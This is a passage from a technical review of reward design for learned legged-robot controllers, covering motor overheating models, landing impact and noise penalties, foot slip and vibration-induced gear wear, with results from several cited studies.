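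The fitted values show that some joints are much more vulnerable to overheating than others. Hip motors sit deep in the torso and lose heat to the air less than half as readily as thigh and calf motors. This fits the overheated hips that Matsuzawa and colleagues found on the wheeled version of the robot. The robot's motion provides only 69 per cent as much extra cooling to the rear motors as to the front ones, because the rear motors are in the wake of the front legs. Calf motors drive their joints through an extra gear stage with a ratio of about 1.9, so a given joint torque produces about 27 per cent as much heat in a calf motor as in a thigh motor.

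Temperature recordings alone cannot determine the scale of the model. If a motor produced twice as much heat, needed twice as much to warm by a degree and lost heat twice as readily, its temperature would follow the same curve. Ségas and colleagues therefore also measured electrical power (battery voltage times current). The robot's idle power was 43.9 W, measured with its motors idle and its body on a plastic stand. When the robot stood or walked, they subtracted the idle and mechanical power from the total and compared the remainder with the squared torques, which gave 0.494 W of Joule heat per (N m)².

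They fixed these constants, along with the known effect of temperature on copper's resistance, and fitted the other 19 parameters to the recorded temperatures. When they fitted all the parameters to temperature alone, the fitted idle power was 18 W instead of the measured 44 W, and the model predicted new runs less accurately.

Ségas and colleagues fitted the model to two runs of more than four hours each, on one Go2 with the manufacturer's controller. They then used it to predict the motor temperatures in 21 other recordings, which included a second Go2, learned gaits and loads of up to 10 kg. The average error was below 1 °C, and no recording had an error above 1.25 °C across its twelve motors. They had used nine of those recordings to choose among 1,129 versions of the network, so the other twelve are the stricter test, and the average error on them was 0.97 °C. All the recordings were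 made indoors, away from wind and direct sun, so the model's accuracy outdoors is unknown.

### From torque to a steady-state temperature

A simplified calculation with the published parameters, which balances the heat a motor produces against the heat it loses, shows how much a small change in torque matters. Take a front thigh motor in 26 °C air, isolated from its neighbours, with an RMS torque of 6 N m while the robot walks at 1 m/s. It produces

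0.494 × 6² + 1.9 = 19.7 W.

At that speed it loses 0.27 W to the air for every degree by which it is warmer than the air, so it settles at

26 + 19.7/0.27 ≈ 99 °C.

That is above the shutdown temperature of about 86 °C. At 5 N m, the motor produces 14.3 W of heat and settles at about 79 °C. Holding a torque above about 5.4 N m would eventually heat the motor past the shutdown temperature.

The heating rate alone is a poor guide to whether a gait will overheat a motor. With the same figures, a motor starting at 26 °C initially warms by 2.0 °C per minute at 5 N m. At 6 N m, a motor already at 80 °C warms by only 0.7 °C per minute, even though it will overheat and the first motor won't.

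The calculation leaves out friction, rising resistance and conduction to neighbouring parts, and the last two can change the answer a good deal. Rising resistance alone would raise the steady-state temperature from 99 °C to about 125 °C at 6 N m, and from 79 °C to about 91 °C at 5 N m, which is above the shutdown temperature. Conduction to cooler parts works in the other direction. Suppose the calf motor beside the thigh motor carries no torque and produces only its idle heat. Heat flows between the two at 0.335 W per degree of difference. Ignoring resistance again, the two temperatures must satisfy

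thigh: 19.7 = 0.27 × (T_thigh − 26) + 0.335 × (T_thigh − T_calf)

calf: 1.9 = 0.27 × (T_calf − 26) + 0.335 × (T_calf − T_thigh)

The solution is about 75 °C for the thigh and 57 °C for the calf. The thigh motor can sustain 6 N m without overheating when the neighbouring motor is idle and can absorb heat.

The full model works the same way with thirteen equations. Written as a matrix equation, they are

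A × T = b,

where T is the list of steady-state temperatures, A contains the rates of heat loss and the effect of temperature on resistance, and b contains the heat sources and the air temperature. Because the equations are linear, a computer solves them in microseconds, and the training program can do so for every simulated robot at every step. Heat capacities drop out, since they affect only how long the motors take to settle.

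The program averages squared torque and joint speed over about a second and assumes an air temperature of 30 °C. It calculates the cooling from airflow using the commanded walking speed instead of the measured one. Ségas and colleagues do this to prevent reward hacking, presumably because a policy could otherwise lower its penalty by walking faster than commanded.

This penalty also discourages brief efforts that would do no harm, because it treats each second of walking as if it would continue indefinitely. In the isolated example, a motor starting at 26 °C would take about 45 minutes to reach 86 °C at 6 N m. A two-minute climb at that torque is safe, but it incurs the same penalty per second as an all-day walk.

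### Making the hottest motor count

The training program converts each steady-state temperature into a score s, which is 0 at 40 °C or below and 1 at 80 °C and keeps rising above that. It combines the twelve scores in a power mean:

penalty = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p), with p = 20.

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p increases, the largest score dominates and the result approaches the maximum. Three invented gaits show the effect:

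| Steady-state temperatures | Average score | Variance of scores | Power mean, p = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve motors at 60 °C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One at 80 °C, eleven at 50 °C | 0.31 | 0.043 | 0.88 |
| All twelve motors at 80 °C | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

A penalty on the average, or equivalently on the sum, would favour the gait with one motor at 80 °C over the gait that keeps every motor at 60 °C. A penalty on variance would treat twelve motors at 80 °C as no worse than twelve at 60 °C. The power mean ranks the three gaits by their hottest motor. A pure maximum would rank them the same way, but cooling the second-hottest motor would not reduce the penalty. With p = 20, cooling any motor that is close to the hottest reduces it.

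### How far a heavier torque penalty gets

Ségas and colleagues built their baseline on DreamWaQ, a method for training four-legged robots to walk without cameras. They trained it on stairs, slopes and other terrain with loads of up to 5 kg. They trained the thermal policy for up to 15,000 rounds and added the new penalty after 5,000, when the policy could already handle the terrain. For this policy, they also removed the baseline's two joint-power terms and its body-height term.

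Their most informative comparison is with the strengthened baseline described earlier, which keeps all the baseline's terms and adds a squared-torque penalty. They simulated each policy on flat ground at 1 m/s and calculated the steady-state temperature of the hottest motor in 30 °C air. With a 5 kg load, the averages were:

| Policy | Hottest motor settles at |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 131 °C |
| Strengthened baseline | 80 °C |
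| Thermal policy, weight −0.2 (used on the robot) | 72 °C |
| Thermal policy, weight −0.3 | 67 °C |

The plain baseline would overheat even without a load, with its hottest motor settling at 91 °C. With the load, strengthening the baseline's torque penalty lowers the temperature by 51 °C, and the thermal policy used on the robot lowers it by 59 °C. The heavier torque penalty therefore gives most of the benefit without a thermal model. At a weight of −0.1, the thermal penalty did not beat the strengthened baseline.

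The remaining 8 °C could still matter. With the 5 kg load, the real robot's gait corresponded to a steady-state temperature 4.6 °C above the simulated average, compared with 0.8 °C without a load. If the strengthened baseline had the same gap under load, its hottest motor would settle near 85 °C in a 30 °C room, just below the shutdown temperature. Ségas and colleagues did not run that policy on the robot, so nobody knows whether the robot would last until the battery ran out.

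It is also unclear how much of the 8 °C is due to the thermal penalty itself. The strengthened baseline was still trained with the body-height term, whereas the thermal policy was trained without it and learned to stand on straighter legs, which reduces the torque at the calf joint. A strengthened baseline without the height term might have closed part of the gap, but Ségas and colleagues do not report that experiment.

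Both ways of reducing heat made the robot follow speed commands less closely on stairs. In simulations of the hardest training terrain, the thermal policy's velocity error on stairs was 18 to 19 per cent higher than the baseline's, a difference of only about 0.02 to 0.03 m/s at a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s. The strengthened baseline had similar increases, with much more variation on open stairs, so the loss probably comes from using less torque in general. On the uphill slope, the robot finished 20 per cent closer to its intended endpoint with the thermal policy than with the baseline. With every policy, the robot completed at least 99.7 per cent of trials without flipping over or hitting its body on the ground.

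### Endurance on the robot

On flat ground at 1 m/s with a 5 kg load, the real Go2 overheated after 19 minutes and 1.1 km under the plain baseline. Under the thermal policy, it walked for 174 minutes and 10.0 km, until the battery was empty, and the hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the shutdown temperature. Room temperature does not explain the difference, because the baseline was tested in the cooler room (22 °C compared with 26 °C). The baseline walked in a crouch, while the thermal policy walked upright.

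In the second test, the robot walked laps of a 239 m factory circuit without a load, over a steep staircase, a ramp and sharp turns. It overheated after 25 laps under the baseline but completed 47 under the thermal policy before the battery ran out. Its hottest motor peaked at 64 °C under the thermal policy.

Lower energy use accounts for much of this gain. The thermal policy reduced the cost of transport, which is the energy a robot uses per unit of weight and distance, from 1.24 to 0.71 with the load and from 1.27 to 0.83 on the circuit. With the load, the robot drew 142 W instead of 244 W. At 244 W, the energy it used in those 174 minutes would have lasted the baseline about 100 minutes, even if it had never overheated. By the same calculation, the baseline could have completed about 31 laps of the circuit on a full battery. If both runs began fully charged, preventing the shutdown accounts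 for about six of the 22 extra laps and lower energy use for the rest.

The manufacturer's controller has the same problem. An unloaded Go2 using it to walk at 1 m/s in a 27 °C room shut down after about two hours, with charge left in the battery. The problem is clearly not limited to policies that research groups train, and the physics of heating doesn't depend on how a controller was made. But the manufacturer's design is unpublished, so this result doesn't show whether hand-designed controllers overheat as readily as learned ones.

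The results come from a preprint by a team at Woven by Toyota and cover one type of robot, the Go2. The thermal model stayed accurate on a second Go2, and the team has published 48 hours of recordings that others can use to check it. The endurance results rest on less evidence, with one run reported per policy on each course. Another type of robot would need its own thermal model, and fitting the Go2's took more than eight hours of recordings.

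A policy without temperature readings also cannot react to a hot motor, so it walks the same way at 85 °C as at 25 °C. The policies of Qian and colleagues and Wan and colleagues receive motor temperatures and can adjust. Without those readings, a robot that starts a job with warm motors or works in a room hotter than 30 °C depends on its gait alone for a safety margin. Ségas and colleagues plan to add a program that changes the commanded speed as the model's predictions change.

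### Total energy and the hottest joint

Because lower energy use contributed so much to the endurance results, simply penalizing energy might seem sufficient. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, trained policies with only four reward terms, one of which penalizes a physical estimate of total power. The estimate is

total power = Joule heating + mechanical power + power spent on raising the robot's mass,

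where Joule heating is a sum over all the joints, calculated from each motor's resistance, gear ratio and torque per unit of current. The program divides the total by one plus the square of the commanded speed, so that fast walking does not incur an excessive penalty.

On a running track, their policy gave the four-legged robot ANYmal a cost of transport of 1.27, 32 per cent lower than the 1.86 measured in an earlier study. The part due to locomotion fell by about half. The earlier figure comes from an older version of ANYmal on a warmer day, so the change in reward may not explain the whole reduction. The robot also walked with straighter knees, much as the Go2 later did under the thermal policy. Straighter knees reduce both total energy use and the heat in the knee motors, so penalizing either one favours them.

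Unlike a penalty on steady-state temperature, an energy penalty doesn't depend on which motor heats up. In the Go2 model, an extra 10 W of heat raises the steady-state temperature of a front thigh motor by about 19 °C and that of a front hip motor by about 37 °C. These figures leave out the body's own warming and the change in resistance. Moving 10 W of heat from the thigh to the hip therefore leaves the energy penalty unchanged but can cause a shutdown. A policy could even save energy overall by concentrating the load on a hip motor.

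An energy penalty may still be enough for many robots. It needs only a few motor constants, and a large enough reduction in total heat will usually cool the hottest motor too. Bjelonic and colleagues do not report motor temperatures. Ségas and colleagues adopted the Bjelonic group's method of matching the simulator to the robot but did not test that group's energy reward. No published experiment has compared that reward with the steady-state penalty on the same robot.

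## Impact forces when feet land

Motors overheat over minutes, but a foot's collision with the ground lasts only a few milliseconds. Its average force follows from Newton's second law:

average force = effective mass × landing speed / stopping time

The effective mass is the part of the leg that stops with the foot. Suppose it is 1 kg, and the foot lands at 1 m/s and stops in 5 milliseconds. The average force is then 1 × 1/0.005 = 200 N, roughly the weight of a 20 kg object, and the peak is higher. Halving the landing speed halves the force, and so does a softer sole that doubles the stopping time.

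Motor torque does not appear in this equation. A foot that falls freely from a height of 5 cm lands at 1 m/s, so a policy can produce the 200 N without commanding any torque. A torque limit does cap how hard a standing leg can press on the ground. For example, with a limit of 20 N m and a lever arm of 0.1 m, the knee can support at most 200 N. But the impact adds to that force, and part of the shock travels up the leg and loads the gears with torque that the policy never commanded. The gears also make the impact harder. A motor behind a 10:1 gear turns ten times as fast as the joint, which multiplies its rotor's effective inertia at the joint by a hundred and raises the effective mass of even a light foot.

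The policy cannot soften an impact that has already begun. Olaf, like many other robots, receives a new command from its policy every 20 milliseconds, so a 5-millisecond impact usually starts and ends between two commands. A faster loop updates the motors 600 times a second, but only to follow targets the policy has already sent. The landing speed and leg stiffness therefore have to be right before the foot touches down.

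A limit on joint speed only loosely controls impact forces, because a leg has to swing quickly between steps and that speed is harmful only at touchdown. A penalty on joint acceleration rises at landings, since the ground jolts the joints, but it also rises with every other quick movement.

### Why simulated force makes a poor penalty

Penalizing the simulator's contact forces is an unreliable remedy because the simulator treats the foot and the ground as rigid. In the simplest rigid model, the foot stops within one time step, so the force depends on the length of that step. The 1 kg foot would produce 200 N in a simulation with 200 steps a second and 500 N in one with 500 steps. Real simulators soften contacts somewhat, but the peak forces still depend on their settings.

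Such spikes also disturb learning. Müller and colleagues note that the physics engine can produce large velocity changes when it resolves a contact, and that the resulting penalties can destabilize the critic, the network that estimates future reward. An enormous penalty on one step can distort the critic's estimates for many similar situations.

*TactileStep* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports landing forces for the same policy in simulation and on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. In simulation, the average force ranged only from 278 N on flat ground to 321 N on descending stairs, while on the robot it ranged from 191 N on flat ground to 405 N when stepping down from a platform. The two measures differ slightly, which may account for part of the mismatch. The simulated one is the maximum force during landing, and the real one is the first rise in force after touchdown.

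Some designers therefore penalize the foot's speed before contact instead, while others cap the penalty or estimate the force with a model fitted to real measurements.

### Slower feet and quieter steps

Much of this work aimed to make robots quieter, so it measured sound. In *Minimizing Acoustic Noise*, Cao, Nie and colleagues (2025) give the usual reasoning for relating sound to landing speed. An impact's sound amplitude is roughly proportional to the square root of its energy. That energy is ½mv², so the amplitude should be proportional to the landing speed v.

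Their policy for the Unitree Go1 quadruped penalizes each foot's downward speed according to its phase φ, which runs from 0 at lift-off to 1 at touchdown:

penalty = −0.05 × e^φ × (downward foot speed)²

The factor e^φ makes the penalty for a given foot speed 2.7 times as large at touchdown as at lift-off. A separate network estimates the phase from the robot's recent sensor readings. The reward also penalizes joint power and joint acceleration, but has no separate term for torque or joint speed. On the real robot, noise fell by about 8 dBA (decibels weighted by the sensitivity of human hearing to each frequency) on average at equal walking speeds. This comparison is with other methods, so the foot-speed term may not explain the whole difference.

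Watanabe, Miki and colleagues (2025) worked on Sony's robot dog aibo, whose owners had complained about its loud footsteps. In *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot*, they penalized the squared speed of a foot at contact, along with joint acceleration and sudden rotation of the body. Training failed to converge with the full penalties from the start, so they began with a weight of −5 on contact speed and raised it to −25 once the simulated robot could follow its commands.

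The policy also sets the stiffness and damping of each joint. Just before a foot lands, it loosens that leg's joints, then stiffens the shoulder to carry the body. Simple switches in the feet signal contact, and without them the policy learned not to walk.

In simulation, the average contact speed fell from 0.417 m/s under the baseline policy to 0.123 m/s under the quiet policy, which means less than a tenth of the impact energy for the same mass. On the real aibo, a microphone in the head recorded less noise at every speed tested than with the baseline or either of Sony's own controllers, but nobody measured force. The baseline used a standard set of walking rewards without the three noise penalties. The quiet policy's reward includes a squared-torque penalty among its general terms, which the baseline probably shared, but neither reward is described as having a limit on joint speed.

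Olaf offers a cleaner comparison, since Müller and colleagues tested the effect of adding a single reward term. It penalizes changes in each foot's vertical velocity from one simulation step to the next:

penalty = −0.0025 × Σ min(Δv², Δv_max²), summed over the two feet

Squaring the change in velocity favours a gradual stop. If a foot goes from 1 m/s to rest in one time step, the sum of Δv² is 1. If it takes ten equal steps, the sum is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Taking the minimum limits the effect of contact spikes, but it also means the term does not favour the gentler of two stops once both reach Δv_max. For example, if Δv_max were 0.5 m/s (an invented value), stopping within one time step would incur the same penalty from 0.5 m/s as from 1 m/s.

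Over a 5-minute run on the real robot, the added term reduced the mean sound level by 13.5 dB, or about 4.7 times lower sound pressure. The robot still moved much like the animation, and a plot of one step shows a lower peak foot speed at impact. Müller and colleagues conclude that the term reduces impact forces, although they did not measure those forces.

Besides the squared-torque penalty already described, Olaf's baseline penalized joint acceleration and departures from the animation's joint speeds. These terms evidently left much avoidable noise. As in the neck test, they have no thresholds, so the policy had no torque or speed limit to meet.

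### Penalizing an estimated force

Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QuietWalk*, wanted to penalize force itself on the G1 without relying on noisy force sensors. They first had the robot walk with pressure-sensing insoles and trained a network to predict the vertical force on each foot from the angles, speeds and accelerations of its joints. The network builds on the robot's equation of motion:

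inertia × acceleration + velocity effects + gravity = joint torques + torques from ground contact

After the network estimates every other term in the equation, the remainder must come from the ground, and the geometry of the legs converts it into a force on each foot. On recordings held out of training, the typical error was about 14 N. Without the part of the training objective that enforces the equation, the error was 106 N for the left foot and 79 N for the right.

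They then froze the network and used its predictions in the walking policy's reward:

penalty = −α × (left force² + right force²)

They raised α gradually so that the robot would learn to walk first. The penalty includes the forces of ordinary support as well as impacts. For a robot that weighs 300 N, the squared forces total 300² = 90,000 when it stands on one leg but 2 × 150² = 45,000 when both legs share the weight equally, so the policy can also reduce the penalty by keeping both feet down longer.

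The insoles took a reading only every 20 milliseconds, so they could miss much of a 5-millisecond peak. A network trained on those readings would learn a smoothed version of the impact. A policy might also find gaits for which the network predicts the wrong force. Comparing predicted and measured force under the finished policy would test this, but Hu and colleagues do not report one.

Hu and colleagues measured the sound of a real G1 walking barefoot at 1.2 m/s on concrete, carpet, wood and a yoga mat, with five trials per condition. Averaged over the four surfaces, the mean noise level fell from 89.5 dBA with an ordinary learned walking policy to 82.3 dBA with the quiet policy, and the peak fell from 104.3 to 99.3 dBA. They mention joint-energy and smoothness terms in their reward but do not list torque or velocity penalties for either policy. Unitree's built-in controller differed from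 the quiet policy by a further 4 dB on average and seems to have been the quieter of the two, so the learned baseline looks easy to beat.

Shoes and floors affected loudness more than the change of policy did. The quiet policy was nearly 20 dB louder in high heels on wood than in sneakers on the yoga mat. Softer materials lengthen the time a foot takes to stop, which no policy controls completely.

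### Landing force measured on the Unitree G1

Wang and colleagues measured both force and sound. They fitted a G1 with thin pressure insoles and gave the policy each foot's total force, contact area and centre of pressure. A program divides every step into swing, pre-landing, landing and stance, so that each penalty applies only when it makes sense. Two of the terms are

before landing: −0.30 × max(downward speed − 0.24, 0)²

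at the end of landing: −0.44 × peak force / body weight

The first term does not penalize a foot moving slower than 0.24 m/s. Other terms penalize a rapid rise in force and reward broad, centred contact during stance. In simulation, the program spreads each rigid contact force over 60 points on the sole to imitate a real insole.

Training uses one critic for rewards that arrive at every time step and another for occasional ones, such as the landing peak. The simulated force when descending stairs was 580 N with a single critic and 321 N with two. This fits Müller and colleagues' concern that rare, large penalties are hard for a critic to learn.

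The researchers compared the policy on the real robot with *Hiking in the Wild*, an earlier policy that uses a depth camera to cross rough terrain. A third policy had the new rewards but no insole input. The table gives averages over 20 samples.

| Terrain | Force: earlier policy | Force: new rewards, no insole input | Force: full method | Peak noise: earlier policy | Peak noise: new rewards, no insole input | Peak noise: full method |
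|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform, step up | 695 N | 372 N | 356 N | 110 dBA | 98 dBA | 83 dBA |
| Platform, step down | 609 N | 446 N | 405 N | 91 dBA | 88 dBA | 76 dBA |
| Stairs, up | 500 N | 375 N | 350 N | 101 dBA | 85 dBA | 72 dBA |
| Stairs, down | 359 N | 353 N | 344 N | 97 dBA | 85 dBA | 67 dBA |
| Slope | 255 N | 205 N | 202 N | 83 dBA | 77 dBA | 70 dBA |
| Flat | 201 N | 202 N | 191 N | 91 dBA | 86 dBA | 67 dBA |

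On platforms and when climbing stairs, the earlier policy completed the movement but landed much harder than necessary. The policy that walked without insole readings reduced the force there almost as much as the full method did. The insoles made a larger difference to noise.

On flat ground, noise fell by 24 dB, a roughly sixteenfold drop in sound pressure, while the measured force fell by only 5 per cent. Descending stairs gave a similar result. If sound and force both simply followed landing speed, they would have fallen together. So neither Olaf's 13.5 dB nor the noise results for the Go1, aibo or QuietWalk can be converted into a reduction in force.

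The sensors may explain part of the discrepancy. The wireless insoles took 25 readings a second, one every 40 milliseconds, so they could easily miss a short spike. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the tests at 100 readings a second and measured similar forces (199 N on flat ground and 428 N stepping down). But those readings were still 10 milliseconds apart, and the repeated tests used only the full method. If the earlier policy produced sharper spikes, the insoles may have underestimated its force by more than the full method's. The slower rise in force may also have removed high-pitched sound without lowering the peak much.

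The comparison with the earlier policy does not isolate the effect of the landing rewards, and Wang and colleagues do not list that policy's torque or velocity penalties. Their own reward penalizes joint torque above 80 per cent of its maximum and joint speed above 90 per cent. When they removed only the soft-landing rewards in simulation and kept those two penalties, the landing force rose on every terrain. This is close to the case of a policy that respects its limits and still lands hard, but they do not report whether the policy stayed within those limits.

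### Force spikes under a fixed torque limit

A robot called Cosmo meets the missing condition, though it was measured less thoroughly. In *Learning to Walk in Costume*, Flores Alvarez, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) trained this 25 kg humanoid, modelled on a film character, to walk with a 4 kg head and bulky protective shells around its feet. Software caps the commanded torque at the motor's limit, both in simulation and on the robot, whatever the policy has learned. The reward has a term for smooth joint motion but no torque penalty.

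The full reward includes a "stumble" term based on contact force and a term that keeps each foot near a reference height. As printed, the stumble term is largest when the force equals a preset maximum, so it discourages forces above that maximum but also rewards approaching it. With both terms, the feet moved in controlled arcs and each landing spread its force over a longer time. When Flores Alvarez and colleagues removed either term, the robot stepped faster and the contact force had sharp spikes, which they considered dangerous to the hardware.

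If the torque cut-off stayed on in these tests, as their description implies, this is a direct example of a policy that obeys a torque limit and still produces impacts that look harmful. It is weak evidence, however, because the text gives no force values and no figures on joint speed limits. The text also does not specify whether the forces come from simulation or from the robot, though the robot seems less likely given the risk.

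None of these studies shows that gentler landings make a robot last longer. Müller et al. expect less wear and a longer life for Olaf, and Hu et al. and Wang et al. cite wear as a reason to reduce impacts, but none of them inspected gears or counted failures. An experiment to measure wear or failures would need many more steps than a five-minute walk provides.

### What softer landings cost

A robot can avoid hard landings by standing still, which is what aibo did in some early training runs. A milder form of this problem remains in policies that do walk. The quietest aibo policy was the worst at climbing, while the loud baseline managed a slope of 7 degrees, the steepest of any policy. Watanabe and colleagues recovered most of the lost climbing ability by raising the maximum height of bumps in the simulated training terrain from 1 cm to 3 cm. The resulting policy climbed about as well as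 the baseline and was still the third quietest they tested.

Cao and colleagues let the user set a number β between 0 and 1 to balance limiting foot speed against following speed commands. Training multiplies the foot-speed penalty by β and the reward for following speed commands by 1 − 0.2β. At β = 1, the penalty has its full weight and that reward is reduced by a fifth.

In *QuietPaw*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) limit noise instead of penalizing it. In simulation, they compute a noise cost for the Unitree Go2. They describe this cost as growing exponentially with contact force and squared impact speed, but the signs in the printed formula would make it fall. The policy takes the permitted cost, from 0 to 1, as an input, so a user can change the limit without retraining.

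Zhang and colleagues compared the adjustable policy with eight policies, each trained for one fixed limit. On even simulated ground, at commanded speeds from 0.5 to 2.25 m/s, the fixed-limit policies exceeded their noise limits by only 0.013 on average but missed the commanded speed by 0.66 m/s. The adjustable policy missed it by 0.30 m/s but exceeded its noise limits by 0.107. On rough ground, both kinds of policy did worse on both measures. Zhang and colleagues describe the adjustable policy as a better compromise, which is true if the robot mainly needs to keep up with the commanded speed. The fixed-limit policies are better for enforcing a strict limit, though a robot that misses its speed by 0.66 m/s may not be very useful.

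In simulation, *TactileStep*'s method slowed the G1 only slightly and did not make it less stable. The robot completed at least as many trials on every terrain as it did with the earlier policy, and its success rate when stepping down from a platform rose from 92 to 100 per cent. But it used more energy on every terrain, including 29 per cent more on flat ground and 40 per cent more on ascending stairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer crossing times and more active joint control may be responsible. Some of the extra energy would probably become heat in the motors, so gentler landings could lead to an earlier thermal shutdown, but they report no motor temperatures.

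## Foot slip, vibration and mechanical wear

A foot that lands softly can still slide afterward. Sliding wears the sole, but the usual tracking reward doesn't penalize it because that reward depends only on how fast the body moves. Suppose a four-legged robot walks at the commanded 1 m/s. A foot that grips the ground moves backward relative to the body at 1 m/s. If the leg sweeps back at 1.04 m/s instead, the foot slips at 4 cm/s, or 1 cm over a quarter of a second of contact. As long as the other feet brake the body enough to hold its speed, the tracking reward is the same as without slip.

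The energy lost is the friction force times the distance. With a friction coefficient of 0.6 and a load of 100 N on the foot, each slip turns

0.6 × 100 N × 0.01 m = 0.6 J

into heat and abrasion. At eight steps a second (two per foot), that is 4.8 W, about 3 per cent of the 142 W that the loaded Go2 drew under its thermal policy. A penalty on total energy would hardly discourage it. A torque limit wouldn't either, since a foot that grips can push against the ground with the same 60 N as one that slides, and the joint torques can be identical. Over 10 km, though, the four feet would slide a total of 800 m.

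### Penalties on sliding feet

The usual remedy is to penalize a foot's horizontal speed whenever it touches the ground. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has a typical version:

penalty = −c × Σ Cᵢ vᵢ², summed over the four feet

Here vᵢ is the horizontal speed of foot i, Cᵢ is 1 during contact and 0 otherwise, and c is the weight. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a study of a different training algorithm for legged robots, uses the speed instead of its square. *FT-WBC* (2026) uses the square and adds a second term for the full velocity of a foot in contact, so horizontal sliding counts twice.

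The exponent on foot speed in a slip penalty affects which slips a policy avoids. If a foot slides 1 cm in 0.25 seconds, the squared speed adds up to 0.0004 over the slip. If it slides the same distance in 0.05 seconds, the total is 0.002, five times as much. The friction energy is 0.6 J in both cases. A squared penalty is therefore smaller for the slow slip, while a penalty on plain speed is the same for both. Neither version includes the load, so a foot that barely touches the ground incurs the same penalty as one that carries half the robot. Multiplying by contact force would correct this but would also add the unreliable force spikes of rigid simulated contacts. A designer could also use an explicit constraint, the general approach that Kim and colleagues favour, to cap the average speed of feet in contact.

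Comparisons that report slip with and without a slip penalty are hard to find. The nearest is an ablation in *PGTT* (2025), a method for walking over rough terrain. Removing its penalty on foot contact, rather than on slip, lowered the success rate on 7 cm stairs from 83.4 to 82.6 per cent. The ablation reports success and speed tracking but not slip.

*Contact-Implicit Optimization of Locomotion Trajectories for a Quadrupedal Microrobot* (2019) measures slip as the distance a foot travels backward divided by the distance the body travels forward. This ratio is 0.02 in the invented walk above. For the microrobot, it averaged 0.10 in the planned motions and 0.24 in the hardware experiments, with a wide spread. The microrobot followed optimized trajectories, not a learned policy, but the gap is a reason not to rely on simulated slip alone.

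### Vibration within the torque limit

A policy can also strain a joint while hardly moving it. Suppose the torque limit is 5 N m and the policy switches a joint between +5 and −5 N m fifty times a second. If the leg's inertia about that joint is 0.05 kg m², the joint swings through only 0.01 radian, about half a degree, and its speed never exceeds 1 rad/s. The average torque is zero, but the RMS torque is 5 N m, so the motor heats as much as if it held 5 N m continuously. At every reversal, the gear teeth also cross the small gap between them, called backlash, and strike the opposite face. This happens 180,000 times an hour.

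The joint's acceleration in this example is 100 rad/s². The weight in Wan and colleagues' reward table makes the penalty 0.0025 points per step, compared with a reward of up to 1 point for following the commanded speed. Their two penalties on changing commands would increase the deduction, but training without such terms does little to discourage shaking.

Optimal control theory explains why training might lead to extreme commands in the first place. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, consider a system whose acceleration depends linearly on an action a between −1 and 1. At each moment, the best action maximizes

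k × a − cost(a),

where k is the value, in future reward, of pushing in the positive direction. With k = 0.5, the result depends on the cost:

| Cost of the action | Best action when k = 0.5 | Actions used in general |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 and 1 |
| Absolute size of a | 0 | −1, 0 and 1 |
| a² | 0.25 | Intermediate values too |

Without a penalty on force, even a slight advantage makes full force the best action. If the task needs a moderate force on average, a policy that uses only the extremes has to alternate between them. A squared penalty prevents this only if it is large enough. With a penalty of 0.1a², the formula for the best action gives k/0.2 = 2.5, which is above the limit of 1, so the best action is still 1. The same reasoning applies to policies that send target angles to a PD controller, because the torque changes in proportion to the target.

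Seyde and colleagues then trained ordinary policies on simulated tasks with four algorithms, including PPO, and compared them with policies that could choose only the two extreme values for each motor. The restricted policies did about as well on most tasks. The ordinary policies could also choose any value in between, but many used mostly the extremes, particularly on a simulated walker and quadruped. All of these actions were within the permitted range by construction. Penalizing the size of actions reduced the use of extremes but also made it harder for ordinary policies to explore. The experiments were simulated, so they show how the behaviour arises but not how it affects a gearbox.

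### What smoother commands did for a drone

In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) measured some of the physical effects of oscillating control signals on a small racing-style quadcopter. The designers of an earlier learned controller, Neuroflight, had tuned its reward heavily for smoothness. The controller followed commands well in simulation, but on the real drone its rapidly oscillating signals could overheat the motors.

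Their method, CAPS, adds two terms to the network's training objective without changing the reward. One penalizes the difference between the actions for two successive states. The other penalizes the difference between the actions for a state and for a slightly altered copy of it, so that sensor noise does not make the command jump. They tested each term separately on the real drone, along with a conventional hand-tuned controller.

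| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Average current |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.0 | 8.1 A |
| Neuroflight | 5.2 | 22.9 A |
| Successive states only | 7.8 | 7.6 A |
| Altered states only | 14.9 | 4.6 A |
| CAPS (both terms) | 9.3 | 4.9 A |

Neuroflight followed commands about as well as the conventional controller but drew almost three times the current, so tracking accuracy did not reflect the extra load. CAPS cut Neuroflight's current by 79 per cent but made its tracking clearly worse.

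That last comparison isn't controlled. The two learned controllers were trained with different rewards. The Neuroflight figures also come from the best policy its designers had trained, while the CAPS figures average ten policies. Mysore and colleagues trained policies on the same plain tracking reward with and without CAPS, but compared them in simulation. With CAPS, the policy tracked about as well and its peak motor use stayed below 20 per cent. They conclude that CAPS reduces motor heating and wear. Less heating is very likely, given the lower current, but they give no temperatures and did not measure wear.

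Filtering the commands would seem simpler. Mysore and colleagues found that a filter added after training can cause overshoot or even a complete loss of control, because it delays the response that the network learned to expect. A filter can work if it is there from the start. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained small humanoids with this one:

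filtered command = 0.8 × previous filtered command + 0.2 × new action

The policy also receives the filter's current state, so it can allow for the delay. If an action alternates between −1 and 1 at every step, the filter reduces it to alternating between −0.11 and 0.11. Even with this filter, the gears in the robots' knees still broke.

### Broken knees on soccer robots

Haarnoja and colleagues trained the Robotis OP3, a 51 cm, 3.5 kg robot, to play one-on-one soccer. Fast gaits and kicks often put excessive stress on the knees when a foot struck the ground or the ball, which broke gears. They added a penalty on knee torque above 5 N m, summed over time. With this penalty and a reward for staying upright, the policies "rarely broke knee gears".

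The 5 N m threshold is higher than the motor's maximum torque, which they set at 4.1 N m in the simulator. The penalty therefore responds to the torque that an impact forces through the joint, which the simulator calculates separately from the motor's own effort. A 5 N m limit on motor torque would never have taken effect. (Their reward table describes the term differently, as the magnitude of knee torque with no threshold.)

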